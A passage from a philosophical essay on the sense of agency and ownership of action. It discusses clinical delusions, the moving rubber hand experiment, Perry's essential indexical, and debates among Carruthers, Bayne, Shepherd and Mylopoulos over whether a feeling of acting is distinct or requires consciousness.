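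It is also unclear why these patients disown only some of their actions. If the comparator has broken down, they should lose the sense of agency for everything they do. De Vignemont and Fourneret suggest that the system fails only occasionally and in particular contexts. Carruthers objects that the only evidence for this is the delusions themselves. He holds that the representation of one's own agency is normally unconscious. If so, patients have something to explain only when they expect to feel in control and notice that they don't, and the delusions are a poor guide to how often the representation is missing.

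The opposite error, claiming an action that nobody performed, occurs in *anosognosia for hemiplegia*, in which people with paralysis on one side fail to register it. An examiner asked one woman, whose left side was completely paralysed, to raise both arms. She raised the right one and said that she had raised the left as well. This is fairly easy to explain if the mark comes from the intention, provided that she intended to raise her left arm and failed to register the feedback that should have corrected her.

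Thought insertion is harder to classify. Some people with schizophrenia report that thoughts in their mind belong to someone else. In a case that the psychiatrist C. S. Mellor published in 1970, a woman said that a television presenter put his thoughts into her mind, as if he were showing pictures on a screen. Braun and colleagues describe thought insertion as a loss of ownership, meaning that the patient has little or no feeling that the thought is her own. Gallagher treats it as a loss of agency, because the patient still finds the thought in her own mind and denies only that she produced it. The woman's report fits Gallagher's reading better, since she described *his* thoughts in *her* mind. But everyone has unbidden thoughts, and most people don't attribute them to someone else, so a missing sense of agency can't be the whole explanation either.

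### A wooden hand

Patients may differ from healthy people in many ways at once, so experiments that change one thing at a time are useful. Kalckert and Ehrsson (2012), in *Moving a rubber hand that feels like your own*, adapted the rubber hand illusion for this purpose. In the original version, the experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the participant's hidden hand in sync, and most participants start to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Kalckert and Ehrsson replaced the stroking with movement. The participant put their right hand in a box with a life-sized wooden hand on top. Both hands wore identical latex gloves, and a thin rod connected the two index fingers, so that when the participant tapped, the wooden finger tapped too.

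Kalckert and Ehrsson tested 104 people in four experiments. In the first, 20 participants rated statements about ownership ("I felt as if the rubber hand was my hand") and agency ("I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw") from −3 to +3. An average of +1 or more counted as a yes. When the fingers moved together, ownership averaged 1.63 and agency 2.44. When the experimenter detached the rod and moved the wooden finger by hand about half a second late, ownership fell to −0.99 and agency to 0.66.

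In the main experiment, participants either moved their own finger (active) or relaxed while the experimenter moved both fingers (passive), and the wooden hand either lined up with the participant's body or pointed the opposite way. Thirty-two people gave the ratings. Another 32 closed their eyes and pointed to where they felt their hidden finger to be, before and after each trial. A positive figure means that the felt position had drifted towards the wooden hand.

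| Movement | Wooden hand | Ownership | Agency | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Aligned | 2.12 | 2.52 | 0.77 cm |
| Active | Reversed | −0.62 | 2.20 | −0.35 cm |
| Passive | Aligned | 1.57 | −0.61 | 0.60 cm |
| Passive | Reversed | −0.91 | −1.50 | −0.004 cm |

The two middle rows form a *double dissociation*: each experience occurs without the other. People who moved a reversed wooden hand felt that they controlled it but not that it was theirs, while people whose finger the experimenter moved felt that the wooden hand was theirs but not that they controlled it. The drift measure supports the ownership ratings, because it depended on the wooden hand's position and not on who was moving it.

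Ownership and agency weren't completely separate. Participants gave higher agency ratings when the hand was aligned, even in the passive condition, where they denied agency overall. For active movements, the paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for this difference, but the test statistic of 2.631 corresponds to about 0.009, which still passes the corrected threshold of 0.0125. Ownership and agency ratings were also correlated (0.50) when people moved an aligned hand, but not significantly in the other three conditions. Kalckert and Ehrsson suggest that controlling one's own body may differ from controlling an outside object, and that the reversed hand may be more like a tool. They describe the evidence for this as indirect, and the questionnaire couldn't test it properly because it didn't distinguish the two kinds of control.

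Passive movement reduced agency more than delay did (−0.61 against 0.66). Kalckert and Ehrsson interpret this to mean that people who intend to move tend to claim the movement they see as their own unless a mismatch cancels the claim, which fits Mylopoulos's idea of a default. They also cite an experiment by Farrer's group in which people could describe a delayed movement as their own but "biased". Participants mostly chose that answer or "me", and seldom attributed the movement to another person. The default may be weaker or broader in some people. Kalckert's thesis, *Moving a rubber hand*, reports that delusion-prone individuals tend to give higher agency ratings when the hand moves passively. This is the opposite of the error made by patients with delusions of control, who claim too little agency.

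The agency ratings may be weaker evidence of a feeling than the ownership ratings, though. The wooden hand is not part of the participant's body, so a high ownership rating can't come from simply knowing the facts. But participants in the active conditions did cause the wooden finger to move, and a person with no feeling of control could have worked that out because the finger moved whenever they moved their own. The debriefings showed that participants hadn't discovered the mechanism, but they could have noticed the correlation without knowing about the rod.

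### What makes the mark mean "me"?

Suppose the brain does mark some actions as one's own. The mark refers to a particular person, as that person's name does, but the two can have very different effects. John Perry gave the classic example in his 1979 paper *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell them about the mess. When he realised that the sack was in his own cart, he stopped following the trail and rearranged the sack.

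Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Although this belief was about him, he kept going round the aisles instead of looking in his own cart. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" wouldn't have helped either if he had forgotten his name. He stopped because he came to hold a belief he would express with "I". This word is an *indexical*, meaning that its reference depends on who uses it, or on when or where it is used. Perry called it essential because a belief expressed with a name or description instead wouldn't explain what he did.

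Suppose a networked computer stamps each event in its log with its identifier, host-17. An entry might record that host-17 sent a command and that a tone followed. The stamp picks out the right machine, but only as one machine among others, and host-18 could store an identical entry. If another entry records that host-17's tones are too loud, and host-17 processes it exactly as it would an entry about host-18, then host-17 is in the same position as Perry on his first lap. The stamp is unnecessary on a machine that works alone. Administrators need it when they merge the logs of several machines, just as an animal needs a "who" system only if it also represents what others do.

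Suppose an engineer then adds a rule that makes the program turn down the loudspeaker of the machine it is running on whenever an entry stamped "host-17" reports excessive volume. Unlike an ordinary name, the stamp now leads the machine to adjust its own loudspeaker. If the engineer copied the program to host-18 without editing it, those same entries would turn down host-18's loudspeaker. So the stamp's first-person role, if it has one, comes from how it affects the machine's behaviour, not from the characters it contains.

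Some philosophers think that this is all first-person meaning requires. Ruth Millikan argued in 1990 that a person's inner term for themselves is more like a name than an indexical, since it always refers to the same person, and that it is special because it connects directly to the person's ability to act. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever went further in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), arguing that Perry's supermarket example is an instance of a much more general phenomenon. Lois Lane, for example, may fail to act on a belief about Clark Kent that she would act on if she thought of him as Superman. If they are right, Perry's example gives us no reason to think that self-reference needs any special ingredient.

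The opposing view is that a mark can mean "me" only to a subject to whom the action already appears as its own. Sydney Shoemaker gave one of the main arguments for something like this view in 1968. If I recognise a man in a mirror as myself by his torn coat, I must already know that my coat is torn. If I know that only because I recognised the wearer of a torn coat as myself by some other feature, I must already know that I have that feature, and so on. At some point I must know something about myself without first identifying anyone as me. Many phenomenologists would say the regress stops at pre-reflective self-awareness, an awareness of oneself that they take to be built into experience before any reflection.

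Shoemaker also held that some self-ascriptions are *immune to error through misidentification*. Someone who feels pain and thinks "I am in pain" can't sensibly wonder whether the person in pain is someone else. Bermúdez applies the idea to action. I can ask whether a piece of bodily behaviour is an action, and whether I am the one performing it. The second question makes no sense for mental actions, if there are any, because I can't be aware of a mental act by introspection and wonder whose it is. Farrer's participants could wonder whose taps they were seeing because they were relying on a video.

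Thought insertion seems to be a counterexample to immunity to error through misidentification, since the patient says that the thought is someone else's. The usual reply is that she doubts who produced the thought, but not that it is in her own mind. This preserves immunity for the judgment "this thought is in my mind" but not for "this thought is my doing". An ownership predicate for actions expresses the second kind of judgment, so even if immunity is the sign of a real subject, the predicate may lack it.

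A functionalist can accept the regress argument and deny that it leads to experience. When host-17 turns down its loudspeaker, it doesn't first look up which machine it is. Its wiring ends the regress, and nothing in the argument requires a feeling to end it. The machine even has a sort of immunity to error if only the process that sends its commands can add the stamp, because it can't then record another machine's command as its own.

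An obvious objection is that this makes first-person meaning too easy to achieve. A thermostat also controls its own heater without first working out which heater is its own, and hardly anyone thinks that it represents itself. The functionalist will probably require the system to use the mark more widely, to plan, learn from its mistakes and correct false attributions. Perry's realisation let him not only stop his cart but also apologise for the mess and buy a better bag next time. But there's no obvious point at which adding uses makes the mark mean "I", and the opponent will say that no number of uses is enough.

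Thomas Metzinger's theory is a possible middle way between the two, but it is incomplete. As Braun and colleagues summarise it, a conscious self-representation feels like *mine* when it is transparent, meaning that the person is aware of what it represents but not that it is a representation. In thought insertion, the representation would be too opaque, and so seem alien. But transparency alone makes content seem real, whether the content is a hand or a chair. For the content to seem mine, the representation must also represent the self, so the theory still needs to explain what makes something a self-representation. And because the theory covers only conscious self-representations, it leaves open whether an unconscious mark could do the same job.

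The clinical cases and the wooden hand show that "my arm" and "my doing" can occur separately, but they don't show whether a person feels "my doing". People who moved the reversed hand gave it an agency rating of 2.20, and they could have given the same rating whether they felt in control of the wooden finger or just knew that they were moving it.

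## Can a system represent its own agency without feeling it?

A person who moves the reversed wooden hand may feel in control of it or may just know that they are moving it. Carruthers argued in 2014 that the standard theories of the sense of agency can't distinguish these cases either. The comparator model, Wegner's theory and multiple-cue theories explain when a mind forms a representation of its own agency, but not why a person would be aware of that representation on one occasion but not on another.

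This is a problem only if the representation can occur without awareness. Carruthers thinks it would be bizarre if it couldn't, because it would then be the only mental representation that is always conscious. That is a reasonable starting assumption but not much of an argument. Bayne (2024) points out in *Against Unconscious Volition* that people who think pain is always conscious usually take "pain" to name a type of experience, and that one might be as sceptical about unconscious pain, judgment or perception as about unconscious volition. So agency might not be the only exception. Carruthers's better argument is that unconscious representations would solve a puzzle about delusions.

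### The occasionality problem

The *occasionality problem* is that patients with delusions of control disown only some of their actions, although a broken comparator should remove their sense of agency for all of them. Wegner's theory faces it too. Carruthers suggests that these patients would fail the theory's priority condition, since there is some evidence that they misrepresent the timing of their actions, but a general fault in timing should also affect all their actions.

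Carruthers rejects the suggestion that the mechanism fails only occasionally, because no independent evidence supports it and nobody has explained what triggers the failures. Even an action's personal significance seems to make no difference to whether the patient disowns it.

Carruthers's own solution combines his view that the representation is normally unconscious with the psychologist Brendan Maher's hypothesis that a delusion is an attempt to explain a strange experience. He says the representation becomes conscious when, for example, people recognize themselves or examine their own experience. On his account, the patients never form the representation but usually have no reason to notice, and the delusion begins when they look for the feeling and don't find it.

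Many people would object that they feel in control of everything they do. Carruthers answers with a demonstration from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A person stares at a point on the wall, holds an unseen playing card out to one side at arm's length, and moves it slowly towards the centre of their vision. Most people are surprised that they can't make out the card's colour and number until it is two or three degrees from the point, which is two or three thumbnail widths at arm's length. We tend to assume that the edges of our vision are sharp and colourful, perhaps because whatever we look at is. In the same way, if the brain represents agency with every action, people will find a feeling of agency whenever they check for one and conclude it was there all along.

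This answers the objection, but it doesn't support Carruthers's view over the alternative, because a feeling that was there all along would also turn up at every check. Bayne thinks there is such a feeling, and that people overlook it because they are attending to something else, such as the glass they are picking up. With vision, people can settle the matter by keeping their eyes still and testing what they can make out at the edge. It's hard to think of a similar test for a feeling of agency that nobody is attending to.

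Carruthers's solution also has a gap much like the one he criticizes. It requires patients to look for the feeling on some occasions and not on others, but he offers no evidence about when they look apart from the delusions themselves. His account is still somewhat simpler, because healthy people presumably check only occasionally too, so he doesn't have to assume a second fault in the patients. An experiment seems a better way than further argument to decide between the two accounts of the delusions. If an experimenter asked a patient to check for a feeling of control after each of fifty ordinary movements, Carruthers should expect the patient to find it missing nearly every time, whereas a patient with an intermittent fault would find it missing only sometimes.

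We would learn little about phenomenal consciousness even from a clear result in Carruthers's favour. A person can notice that something is missing just by checking a record and finding no entry, much as a computer program can report that a file doesn't exist. Carruthers needs a distinction between representations that reach a person's reasoning and representations that don't, which Block's concept of access consciousness supplies. The solution would work just as well for someone whose representations of agency were always accessible on request but had never felt like anything. Maher's hypothesis refers to strange *experiences*, but the surprise of finding no record might be strange enough to fit it.

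### Attention and report

Carruthers admits that "looking for" the feeling is a metaphor. Replacing it with a mechanism would mean answering what Dennett calls the *Hard Question*, which asks what happens after the mind has formed a representation. Something must distinguish the representations that a person becomes aware of from the rest. This question is different from the "hard problem" of explaining how physical processes could produce experience at all. People who ask the Hard Question assume that some difference in structure or function will answer it. Those who think that no such difference could explain experience will regard any answer as, at best, a theory of access.

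Perhaps a representation of agency becomes conscious when the person attends to it. Research on vision gives this idea some support, since people absorbed in a task can fail to see a woman in a gorilla suit. But there is also evidence that people can attend to things they don't see. Carruthers describes an experiment by Norman, Heywood and Kentridge (2013) that builds on an earlier finding. When a screen shows two rectangles and a cue appears at one end of one of them, people name the colour of a target faster if it appears in the same rectangle than if it appears equally far from the cue in the other. Psychologists take this as a sign that people attend to whole objects and not just to places.

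Norman and his colleagues repeated the task with invisible rectangles. They filled the screen with small striped patches that switched rapidly between vertical and horizontal. The patches inside the rectangles switched out of step with the rest, so they were horizontal whenever the background was vertical. Participants saw only flicker. When asked to guess whether a display contained rectangles, they did no better than chance. Yet they responded faster to targets in the cued rectangle, so they seem to have been attending to shapes they couldn't see.

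If so, attention isn't sufficient for awareness, at least in vision. It may still be necessary, and the gorilla suit experiment suggests that it sometimes is. Carruthers sees no reason why agency should be an exception, but the comparison is loose. Unlike the rectangles, which were at particular places on a screen, a representation of one's own agency isn't anywhere in view, and it's unclear what attending to it would involve, other than thinking about it. If Bayne is right that people have a faint background experience of most of what they do, attention isn't necessary for the sense of agency either.

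Another answer is that a representation is conscious when the person can report it in words. Experimenters already treat reports as their best evidence of what people experience, so this answer would at least fit their practice. Carruthers rejects it because of animals that recognize themselves in mirrors. In the standard test, which Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970, an experimenter secretly puts an odourless, non-irritating dye on a part of the animal's body that it can't see without a mirror, such as its forehead. The animal passes if it directs significantly more behaviour at the mark when it can see its reflection. Chimpanzees, orang-utans, gorillas raised by humans, bottlenose dolphins and magpies have passed.

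Carruthers argues from these results that a conscious sense of agency can't depend on verbal report. The argument is that to recognize its own image, an animal has to notice that the movements in the mirror match the ones it is making, which requires knowing what it is doing. Providing this knowledge is a function of the sense of agency, so the animals that pass have a sense of agency even though they can't talk.

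The weak point is the word "conscious". The animal needs information about its own movements, and perhaps a representation of its own agency, but Carruthers has just argued that such representations are usually unconscious. He lists self-recognition among the occasions when they become conscious, but the mirror test can't support that claim, because an animal that did the matching unconsciously would also touch the mark. The animal may not even need to represent itself as the *agent* of the movements. Detecting that the image moves whenever the animal does could be enough.

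So the test is decent evidence for a representation, but poor evidence that any experience accompanies it. Carruthers may still be right that feeling in control doesn't require being able to report it. A person who temporarily loses the ability to speak presumably still feels in control when lifting a cup. Oddly, in his paper on the metacognitive model of agency, Carruthers agrees with Dennett that forming a report is part of a person's awareness of a feeling. It's hard to see how that could be true of a magpie's awareness, if magpies have any.

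### Several uses, or a different vehicle

The answers that appeal to attention and to report are both functionalist, and each identifies consciousness with a single use of the representation. Dennett's own theory and global workspace theory, which a later section describes, are also functionalist, but they identify consciousness with many uses together. Carruthers regards these two theories as still viable. He argues that attention isn't sufficient for consciousness and that report isn't necessary, but a theory that required attention along with availability for planning, memory and choice could accept both points.

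If a theory combines several uses and holds that consciousness requires all of them, a single conscious creature that lacks one refutes the theory. If consciousness requires only enough of them, the theory's defenders need to specify how many, and there may be no good reason to draw the line in one place rather than another. A functionalist could reply that consciousness itself has vague boundaries. That is easier to accept for access, which plainly comes in degrees, than for experience, because many people think there either is something it is like or there isn't.

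*Vehicle theories* instead explain consciousness by the vehicle of a representation, the physical thing that carries its content, as ink carries the content of a sentence. The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jonathan Opie proposed in 1999 that people are conscious of all and only the contents that have an *explicit* vehicle, a physically distinct object with a single meaning. In a brain, this would be something like a stable pattern of activity across a layer of neurons. A content would be unconscious when the brain is only disposed to produce such a pattern.

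On this theory, the person who presses the key has a conscious sense of agency if a stable pattern in their brain carries the content *my press produced that tone*. Otherwise they are only disposed to produce that pattern. The comparator's output would then have to be a disposition rather than a representation in the usual sense. A match between prediction and feedback changes what the brain is disposed to do next, and "looking for" the feeling turns that disposition into a pattern. This would explain why people find the feeling whenever they check for it, even though they didn't have it a moment earlier.

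Carruthers likes vehicle theories partly because the evidence against attention and report doesn't count against them. The invisible rectangles are a partial exception, because something in the participants' brains kept track of them well enough to speed up responses. O'Brien and Opie have to say that this was never a stable pattern, which is a claim for neuroscience to test. They also argue that a vehicle theory could be true only of connectionist systems, in which networks of simple units do the computing.

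A vehicle theory also allows two systems to use the same content in exactly the same way while only one of them is conscious of it. Functionalists will find this implausible. If a disposition to produce the pattern could guide speech, planning and memory as well as the pattern does, they will ask why we should deny that the person is aware of what they are talking about. O'Brien and Opie might reply that no disposition could do all that. But then the difference in use would be as good a candidate as the difference in vehicle for what makes the content conscious.

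### What the feeling might be for

One way to approach the Hard Question is to ask what a conscious sense of agency does that an unconscious representation doesn't. In the metacognitive model, Carruthers suggests that it makes information available. People can't consult the comparison between their predictions and the feedback, but they can become aware of the resulting feeling, a kind of summary that lets them know whether their action is succeeding.

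*Feelings of Agency*, a set of lecture notes on philosophical psychology, contains an argument that this summary is a feeling. People report more or less control depending on how easy it was to select an action, which experimenters can alter with helpful or misleading cues. A participant who thought hard about the question ought to answer "I don't know", since psychologists often trick people. But participants give consistent answers that seem to reflect ease of selection, so the notes conclude that they must be answering from a feeling rather than from reflection. The argument makes reflection unlikely, but ease of selection could still influence the answer without anyone feeling anything. Unconscious monitoring does seem to occur. Carruthers cites work by Reder and Schunn suggesting that people choose the problem-solving strategies that have worked best for them, even when they are unaware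 of the strategies and of how often each has worked.

Shepherd gives the feelings a larger role in *Salvaging the “sense of agency”*, a paper forthcoming in *The Journal of Philosophy*. He thinks existing work on the sense of agency has conceptual problems, and that a revised notion can help explain what consciousness contributes to guiding action. On his account, the mind monitors two aspects of how it controls an action: *action quality*, which gives rise to feelings of fluency, control or reliability, and *action cost*, which gives rise to feelings of effort or strain. Cognitive control, the set of processes that keep behaviour in line with a person's goals, then uses these feelings to guide and drive the planning and execution of movements.

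Someone carrying a tray of glasses upstairs may slow down or make two trips if the tray starts to feel unsteady. If it feels steady but heavy, they may carry on to the landing and rest. They don't need to know which muscle is tiring or which prediction has failed, and the same two feelings would be useful in typing or driving. Shepherd's account is thus broader than one that limits the sense of agency to whether an action is one's own, since the person with the tray has no doubt about that. In *Conscious cognitive effort in cognitive control*, he also notes a common view that mental effort is integral to the cost–benefit computations on which cognitive control depends.

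The obvious worry is that numbers could serve the same function as feelings. A robot could store a steadiness of 0.4 and a cost of 0.8, and slow down whenever its steadiness fell below 0.5. Nothing in the description of the task seems to require the robot to feel unsteady at 0.4.

Shepherd has a reply in another paper, *How to think about the functions of consciousness*, written with Bayne. They argue that researchers are wrong to look for functions that can't occur without consciousness. They accept that unconscious metacognition may be possible, but they think this is no evidence either way about whether consciousness often contributes to metacognition. Consciousness might make a capacity faster or more precise without being necessary for it, just as seeing someone's face helps us judge their mood but isn't necessary for judging it. Conversely, a car can't reach 180 miles per hour without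 a working starter, but the starter explains very little about its speed. They also warn against expecting consciousness to do the same thing in every system, just as what petrol does depends on the vehicle.

This seems right about functions, and it means that the robot is no objection to Shepherd's account of people. But it doesn't help show that the sense of agency *requires* consciousness to function. If feelings of unsteadiness and effort are just how humans happen to monitor their actions, another system could monitor its own actions in some other way.

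### Could a volition be unconscious?

In his paper on volition, Bayne defends the claim that volitions are essentially conscious. A *volition*, in his sense, is roughly a representation that starts and guides behaviour. Someone can keep an intention for years while thinking about other things, but a volition exists only while it is influencing what they think or do. On his view, a state that started and guided behaviour unconsciously wouldn't be a volition. Philosophers such as Alfred Mele and David Rosenthal disagree, and hold that volitions can be unconscious.

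Bayne's main example is the anarchic hand, which may lift a cup of tea to the patient's lips although the patient knows the tea is too hot to drink. Something in the patient must represent the goal, but it doesn't respond to what the patient knows or wants. Bayne compares this to a dieter who reaches for a doughnut at an office party, but who would stop if told that it was poisonous or offered a million dollars to resist it. As far as Bayne knows, neither would affect an anarchic hand, and the patient would have to restrain it, for example by sitting on it. He concludes that the representation guiding the hand isn't a volition, because it isn't properly integrated with the patient's beliefs and intentions.

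From this he develops what he calls the *master argument*:

1. Volition belongs to the person as a whole, not to one of their parts.
2. Anything that belongs to the person as a whole must be able to contribute to *central coordinating agency*, in which information makes rational contact with the person's judgments, intentions and desires.
3. Only conscious representations can contribute to central coordinating agency.
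4. Therefore, unconscious volitions are impossible.

Bayne considers the first premise self-evident and the second secure, so his argument depends mostly on the third. He means "conscious" in the phenomenal sense, so he can't make the premise true by definition, and he defends it by analogy with perception. Unconscious sensory information can speed up or slow down a person's thinking, but they have to be conscious of it to use it in their decisions.

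This evidence has the weakness that Block found in arguments from blindsight, since the lack of access alone could explain the failure. At most, it shows that experience and access go together in humans. Bayne concludes that unconscious volitions are not *possible*. To show this, he needs to rule out a creature like the superblindsighter, whose unfelt information is available to all of her reasoning, but he gives no argument that such a creature is impossible.

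Everyday actions may also be a problem, since people pace the room while lost in thought, apparently without experiencing the pacing. Bayne doesn't want to treat pacing like the movements of an anarchic hand, because the person would stop on noticing a venomous snake in the corner. That seems right, and it shows that what the person knows can influence the pacing. So Bayne has to say that they are dimly aware of pacing the whole time. If Carruthers is right that actions normally come with only an unconscious representation of agency, pacing may well be a counterexample to the third premise. As with the constant feeling of agency, introspection can't easily decide the matter.

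Bayne deals better with an objection from neuroscience. In Benjamin Libet's experiments, people flexed a wrist whenever they liked and reported when they first became aware of the urge or decision to move. A slow build-up of electrical activity at the scalp, the *readiness potential*, began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people reported awareness only about 200 milliseconds before it. Rosenthal infers that the volition was unconscious at first. Bayne replies that the early activity might be an urge and not a volition. Researchers find the readiness potential by averaging recordings from the moments before a movement, so they don't know how often it occurs without one. Aaron Schurger and his colleagues have also argued that it is an artefact of this averaging, which lines up the recordings at the moment when fluctuating activity crosses a threshold. Either explanation would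 block Rosenthal's inference.

Even if Bayne is right about volition, it wouldn't follow that the sense of agency is always conscious, because the representation *my press produced that tone* is not a volition. It doesn't start the press, and it may not be complete until the tone has sounded. A person might consciously press the key and then register unconsciously that the press had produced the tone. Bayne could extend his argument by saying that a representation of agency belongs to the person only if it can contribute to central coordinating agency, and that it must therefore be conscious. Carruthers's unconscious representations would then belong to parts of the person, like the computations that keep someone balanced on a rocky beach. Carruthers could accept this description without changing the rest of his theory, unless Bayne could also show that these representations never influence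 the person's reasoning.

In the paper with Shepherd, Bayne calls volition a "messy" category, because starting and controlling an action involves perception, memory, planning and motor control in varying combinations. Shepherd and Bayne conclude that volition is a poor target for theories about what consciousness does. If different actions draw on different capacities, one premise about consciousness is less likely to hold for all of them, though volition could perhaps be messy in its workings and still be essentially conscious.

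### The sufficiency argument

We can now state the case against the two ingredients more precisely:

1. A sense of agency is an experience of control.
2. A system could have a causal representation with an ownership predicate, and use it in every way that a person does, without experiencing anything.
3. If one thing can occur without another, it isn't sufficient for the other.
4. Therefore, a causal representation with an ownership predicate isn't sufficient for a sense of agency, however the system uses it.

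The first premise is a definition, and the third just says what "sufficient" means. Everything depends on the second.

A weaker version of the argument drops the clause about use from the second premise and the conclusion, leaving only the claim that the ingredients can *sometimes* occur without experience. A functionalist can accept this claim, but Tramacere probably can't, because she ties awareness of action to the causal representation alone. To reject it, she would have to deny that Carruthers's unconscious states are representations of the right kind.

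The functionalist rejects the second premise of the full argument. According to *Function and Phenomenology* (1995), subjective experience is identical to certain functions that carry information and control behaviour. If so, a system that used the representation in every way a person does would have the experience, and imagining otherwise would be like imagining a glass of water with no H₂O in it. Functionalists defend this identity partly because it is simple and partly because it explains why the structure of experience corresponds to the organization of the brain. That correspondence is weaker evidence than it seems, because it would also hold if brain processes caused experience without being identical to it. Functionalists also have to find out *which* functions constitute experience, and although the troubles with attention and report suggest that this won't be easy, not having identified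 the functions is no reason to think they don't exist.

Block's view that experience is distinct from any function supports the second premise. Vehicle theorists can accept the premise too, although they think experience is entirely physical. They would say the unfeeling system has the right content and uses but the wrong vehicle. So someone can accept the argument without believing in a soul or anything else nonphysical.

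Rejecting the second premise doesn't make someone a functionalist either. If only conscious representations can contribute to central coordinating agency, as Bayne claims, then a system that used the representation as a person does would have to be conscious of it. Experience would be necessary for that use but not identical to it. In *Conscious Action/Zombie Action*, Shepherd gives a related reason to doubt that people could act as they do without experience. He argues that the neural activity underlying the experience of trying to do something isn't distinct from the activity underlying the trying itself. If so, nobody could remove the experience from a human brain and leave the trying intact. But the second premise is about any possible system, and one without neurons might try in another way.

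Some people are unsure whether a system's function determines whether it has experiences. They may find the unfeeling system easy to imagine and still not know whether it is possible, just as someone who had never studied chemistry could imagine water without hydrogen. They therefore can't assert the second premise, only that nobody has ruled such a system out. This means that nobody has shown the ingredients to be sufficient, but it doesn't show that they are insufficient.

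## Is there a distinct feeling of acting?

The sufficiency argument describes a system that lacks an experience of control. Some philosophers doubt that people have such an experience either, at least as something separate from perceiving their bodies and knowing what they mean to do. If these philosophers are right, a system that perceived and thought consciously wouldn't need a further feeling to have a sense of agency. Introspection is unlikely to settle the matter, because one person may find a feeling of being the agent while another finds only sensations and thoughts, and neither can check the other's report.

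### Raising an arm and having it raised

Philosophers often argue from *phenomenal contrast*. They compare two experiences that feel different overall but are otherwise as similar as possible, and ask what best explains the difference. For example, a woman raises her arm, then relaxes and lets somebody else lift it along the same path. Nearly everyone agrees that the two episodes feel different to her.

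Horgan, Tienson and Graham held in 2003 that there is something it is like to act voluntarily, and that this includes more than the experience of one's body moving. Mylopoulos defends a version of this view in *The Proprietary Nature of Agentive Experience* (2022). She calls the experience *proprietary*, meaning that, unlike seeing red, it isn't just a kind of sensory or cognitive experience. It must also accompany action fairly reliably, though not perfectly, since people can feel that they are acting when they dream of flying, and can sleepwalk without that feeling.

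The contrast between raising your arm and having it lifted shows only that the two feel different. Raising it might add a feeling of acting, or having it lifted might add a feeling of passivity. Even if raising the arm does add something, the contrast doesn't show whether that is a new kind of experience or a mixture of familiar ones.

The two cases also differ in other ways. When somebody lifts the woman's arm, she feels a grip on her wrist and may not know when the movement will start. An experimenter could remove these differences with a padded machine and a countdown. But the woman contracts her muscles only when she raises the arm herself, and removing that difference would make the active case passive.

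### A feeling of being moved

Jesse Prinz argued in 2012 that people have a feeling of being controlled but no feeling of being the controller. On this view, a person notices something odd when her arm goes up without her raising it, and that oddness is absent when she raises it herself. Prinz can explain the anarchic hand in the same way, since the patient may have gained a feeling of alienation rather than lost a feeling of doing. Mylopoulos argues similarly in *Agentive awareness is not sensory awareness* (2014) that the existence of pain doesn't show that people experience painlessness the rest of the time.

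In the 2022 paper, however, Mylopoulos argues against Prinz. She says we should expect several kinds of agentive experience because even reaching for a mug involves an intention, perception, attention and a series of motor commands. This isn't very convincing, because digestion is also complicated and we don't expect it to produce several kinds of experience. She has a better argument from cases where the degree of control varies. Someone who signs their name with each hand in turn feels like the author of both signatures, but feels more in control of the one written with their usual hand. Neither hand moves passively, so a feeling of passivity can't explain the difference. Prinz could reply that the clumsy signature comes with a feeling of disruption, which the fluent one lacks. But this reply seems strained when applied to a pianist who is delighted to find a difficult passage finally under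 control.

Horgan tried another approach in 2012. He asks us to imagine a woman who is physically and functionally identical to an ordinary person and has all the same sensory experiences, but never experiences her movements as coming from herself. He suggests that all her movements might seem to her just to happen, like the kick when a doctor taps her knee. If we can imagine her in as much detail as we like, he argues, ordinary people must have an experience that she lacks.

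Mylopoulos objects that we can follow this suggestion by adding a feeling of passivity, without removing any feeling of acting. Being able to imagine someone who lacks a feeling doesn't show that the rest of us have it. For example, we can easily imagine someone who doesn't feel their hair growing, though we don't feel ours growing either. Horgan's thought experiment also requires us to separate experience from function, so it is unlikely to persuade a functionalist.

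### A mixture of familiar experiences

A more moderate sceptic accepts that acting feels like something, but says that the feeling consists of intentions, perceptual expectations and perceptual experiences. Mylopoulos attributes this view to Grünbaum. When the woman raises her arm, she intends to raise it, expects to feel it rise, and then feels it rise. When somebody else lifts it, she still feels it rise but doesn't intend to raise it.

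In *The Phenomenology of Agency*, Bayne (2008) challenges sceptics to explain why so many people seem to find an experience of agency if there isn't one. He considers whether they could be misdescribing bodily sensations, but answers that a muscle spasm involves a sensation of movement without any experience of acting. People also experience themselves as deliberating and making decisions, which they don't experience as movements in the head.

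People who report a feeling of acting may just be misdescribing a judgment that they are acting. Bayne argues against this by comparing the anarchic hand with *utilization behaviour*, in which patients can't help using whatever objects are nearby. They may put on a second pair of sunglasses over the first, but they show no inclination to disown what they do. One patient had utilization behaviour in his right hand and an anarchic left hand, and only the left hand troubled him. Bayne suggests that the patient experienced the two hands differently, and that persuading him that he was the agent of both movements, or of neither, wouldn't have changed that experience. Similarly, the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length.

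Mylopoulos replies that nobody has shown that a sincere change of belief would leave an anarchic-hand patient's experience unchanged. These patients also know they can't stop the hand and that it does things they don't want, which might explain why they disown its actions. That explanation could also cover the man with both disorders, provided that only his left hand acted against his wishes.

Bayne's examples don't refute the moderate view. A spasm happens without an intention, so the moderate sceptic already expects it to feel different from an action. Mylopoulos tries to answer this sceptic by showing that neither intention nor sensation is enough to explain the feeling of acting. When researchers used a drug to paralyse a limb in three volunteers and asked them to move it, all three reported a strong sense of effort, as if trying to shift something immensely heavy. Some also had illusions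 of movement, but they could tell these apart from the effort, so trying to move and moving feel different. Sensory feedback doesn't seem to explain the feeling of acting either, since people report being aware of acting slightly before their muscles become active.

That leaves expectation, which can come before any muscle activity. In her cognitive account of agentive awareness, Mylopoulos doubts that people are ever conscious of their motor predictions. She also asks why predicting the sensations of a movement should make it feel like acting rather than like being moved. The moderate sceptic can answer that the intention makes the difference. So her evidence counts against each ingredient alone, but not obviously against their combination.

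### What the experiments can show

Grünbaum contrasts the hypothesis that motor comparisons produce a distinctive feeling of agency with the simpler hypothesis that they are largely unconscious. He argues that experimenters haven't shown that their results favour the first.

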